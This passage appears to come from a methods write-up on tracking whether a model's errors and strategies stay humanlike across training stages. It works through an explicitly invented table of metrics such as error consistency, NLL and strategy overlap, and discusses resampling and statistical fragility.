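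Uncertainty also comes from the choice of puzzles and people. The dependence between checkpoints helps here, because they all face the same puzzles and their shared errors partly cancel when scores are compared. If two scores each have a standard error of 0.05 and their errors correlate at 0.8, the standard error of the difference is about 0.03, compared with 0.07 if the errors were independent. To get this benefit, researchers should use each resample of puzzles and people to recalculate the scores of all the checkpoints.

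### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. They compare five checkpoints with a typical person who solves 70% of the 1,000 puzzles:

| Invented data | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Halfway through reinforcement learning | End of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Error consistency (κ) | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
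| κ as a share of the highest possible | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Correlation with human difficulty | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Penalty on human choices (NLL) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| NLL at the best temperature | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Strategy overlap | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Strategy overlap takes the smaller of the person's share and the model's share for each strategy and adds them up. If people use three strategies 60%, 30% and 10% of the time and a model uses them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time, the overlap is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6.

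During fine-tuning, κ falls, but almost entirely because accuracy rises. The same puzzles remain hard for the model, and it uses much the same strategies, so the best explanation is that it has become more skilled. The evidence for this would be stronger if its remaining mistakes also became more like those of experienced solvers.

Preference training changes only the penalty on human choices, and adjusting the temperature removes the change, so the cause is overconfidence.

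Halfway through reinforcement learning, the measures give conflicting results. The model's strategies look less human, but it still fails the same puzzles as people. It may have found a new method that fails on the same puzzles, or it may use the old method and describe it differently. Rewriting all the solutions in one plain style would help distinguish these explanations, as would testing whether the stated steps lead to the model's answers. Without those checks, we would conclude only that the written working has changed.

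By the end of training, the model's mistakes and which puzzles are hard for it have also become less like people's. Accuracy has risen by only one point since the previous checkpoint, so greater skill is a poor explanation and a change of method is now the most likely one. The steady NLL at the best temperature is only weak evidence against a change of method, because a model can change how it solves puzzles and still predict which lotteries people prefer.

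Even this result would be fragile in a single run. κ's share halves when shared mistakes fall from 74 out of 130 to 52 out of 120. A simple test that treats the mistakes as independent gives p = 0.03 for that fall. With 400 puzzles instead of 1,000, the same change could easily be due to chance.

If the model's mistakes become less humanlike but its strategies don't, researchers should check the unlabelled steps for a new method and the answer key for errors. If NLL gets worse at every temperature but the puzzle results stay the same, the model has become worse at predicting what people prefer. This is drift on the NLL measure, but it isn't evidence that the model solves problems in a new way.

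We wouldn't average the measures into one score. In the example, an average would fall both when the model became overconfident and when it changed its method, so it wouldn't show which had happened. We would instead decide before the study which measures would count as evidence of a new method. For problem solving, we would choose mistakes and strategies, and require both to change in most of the runs.
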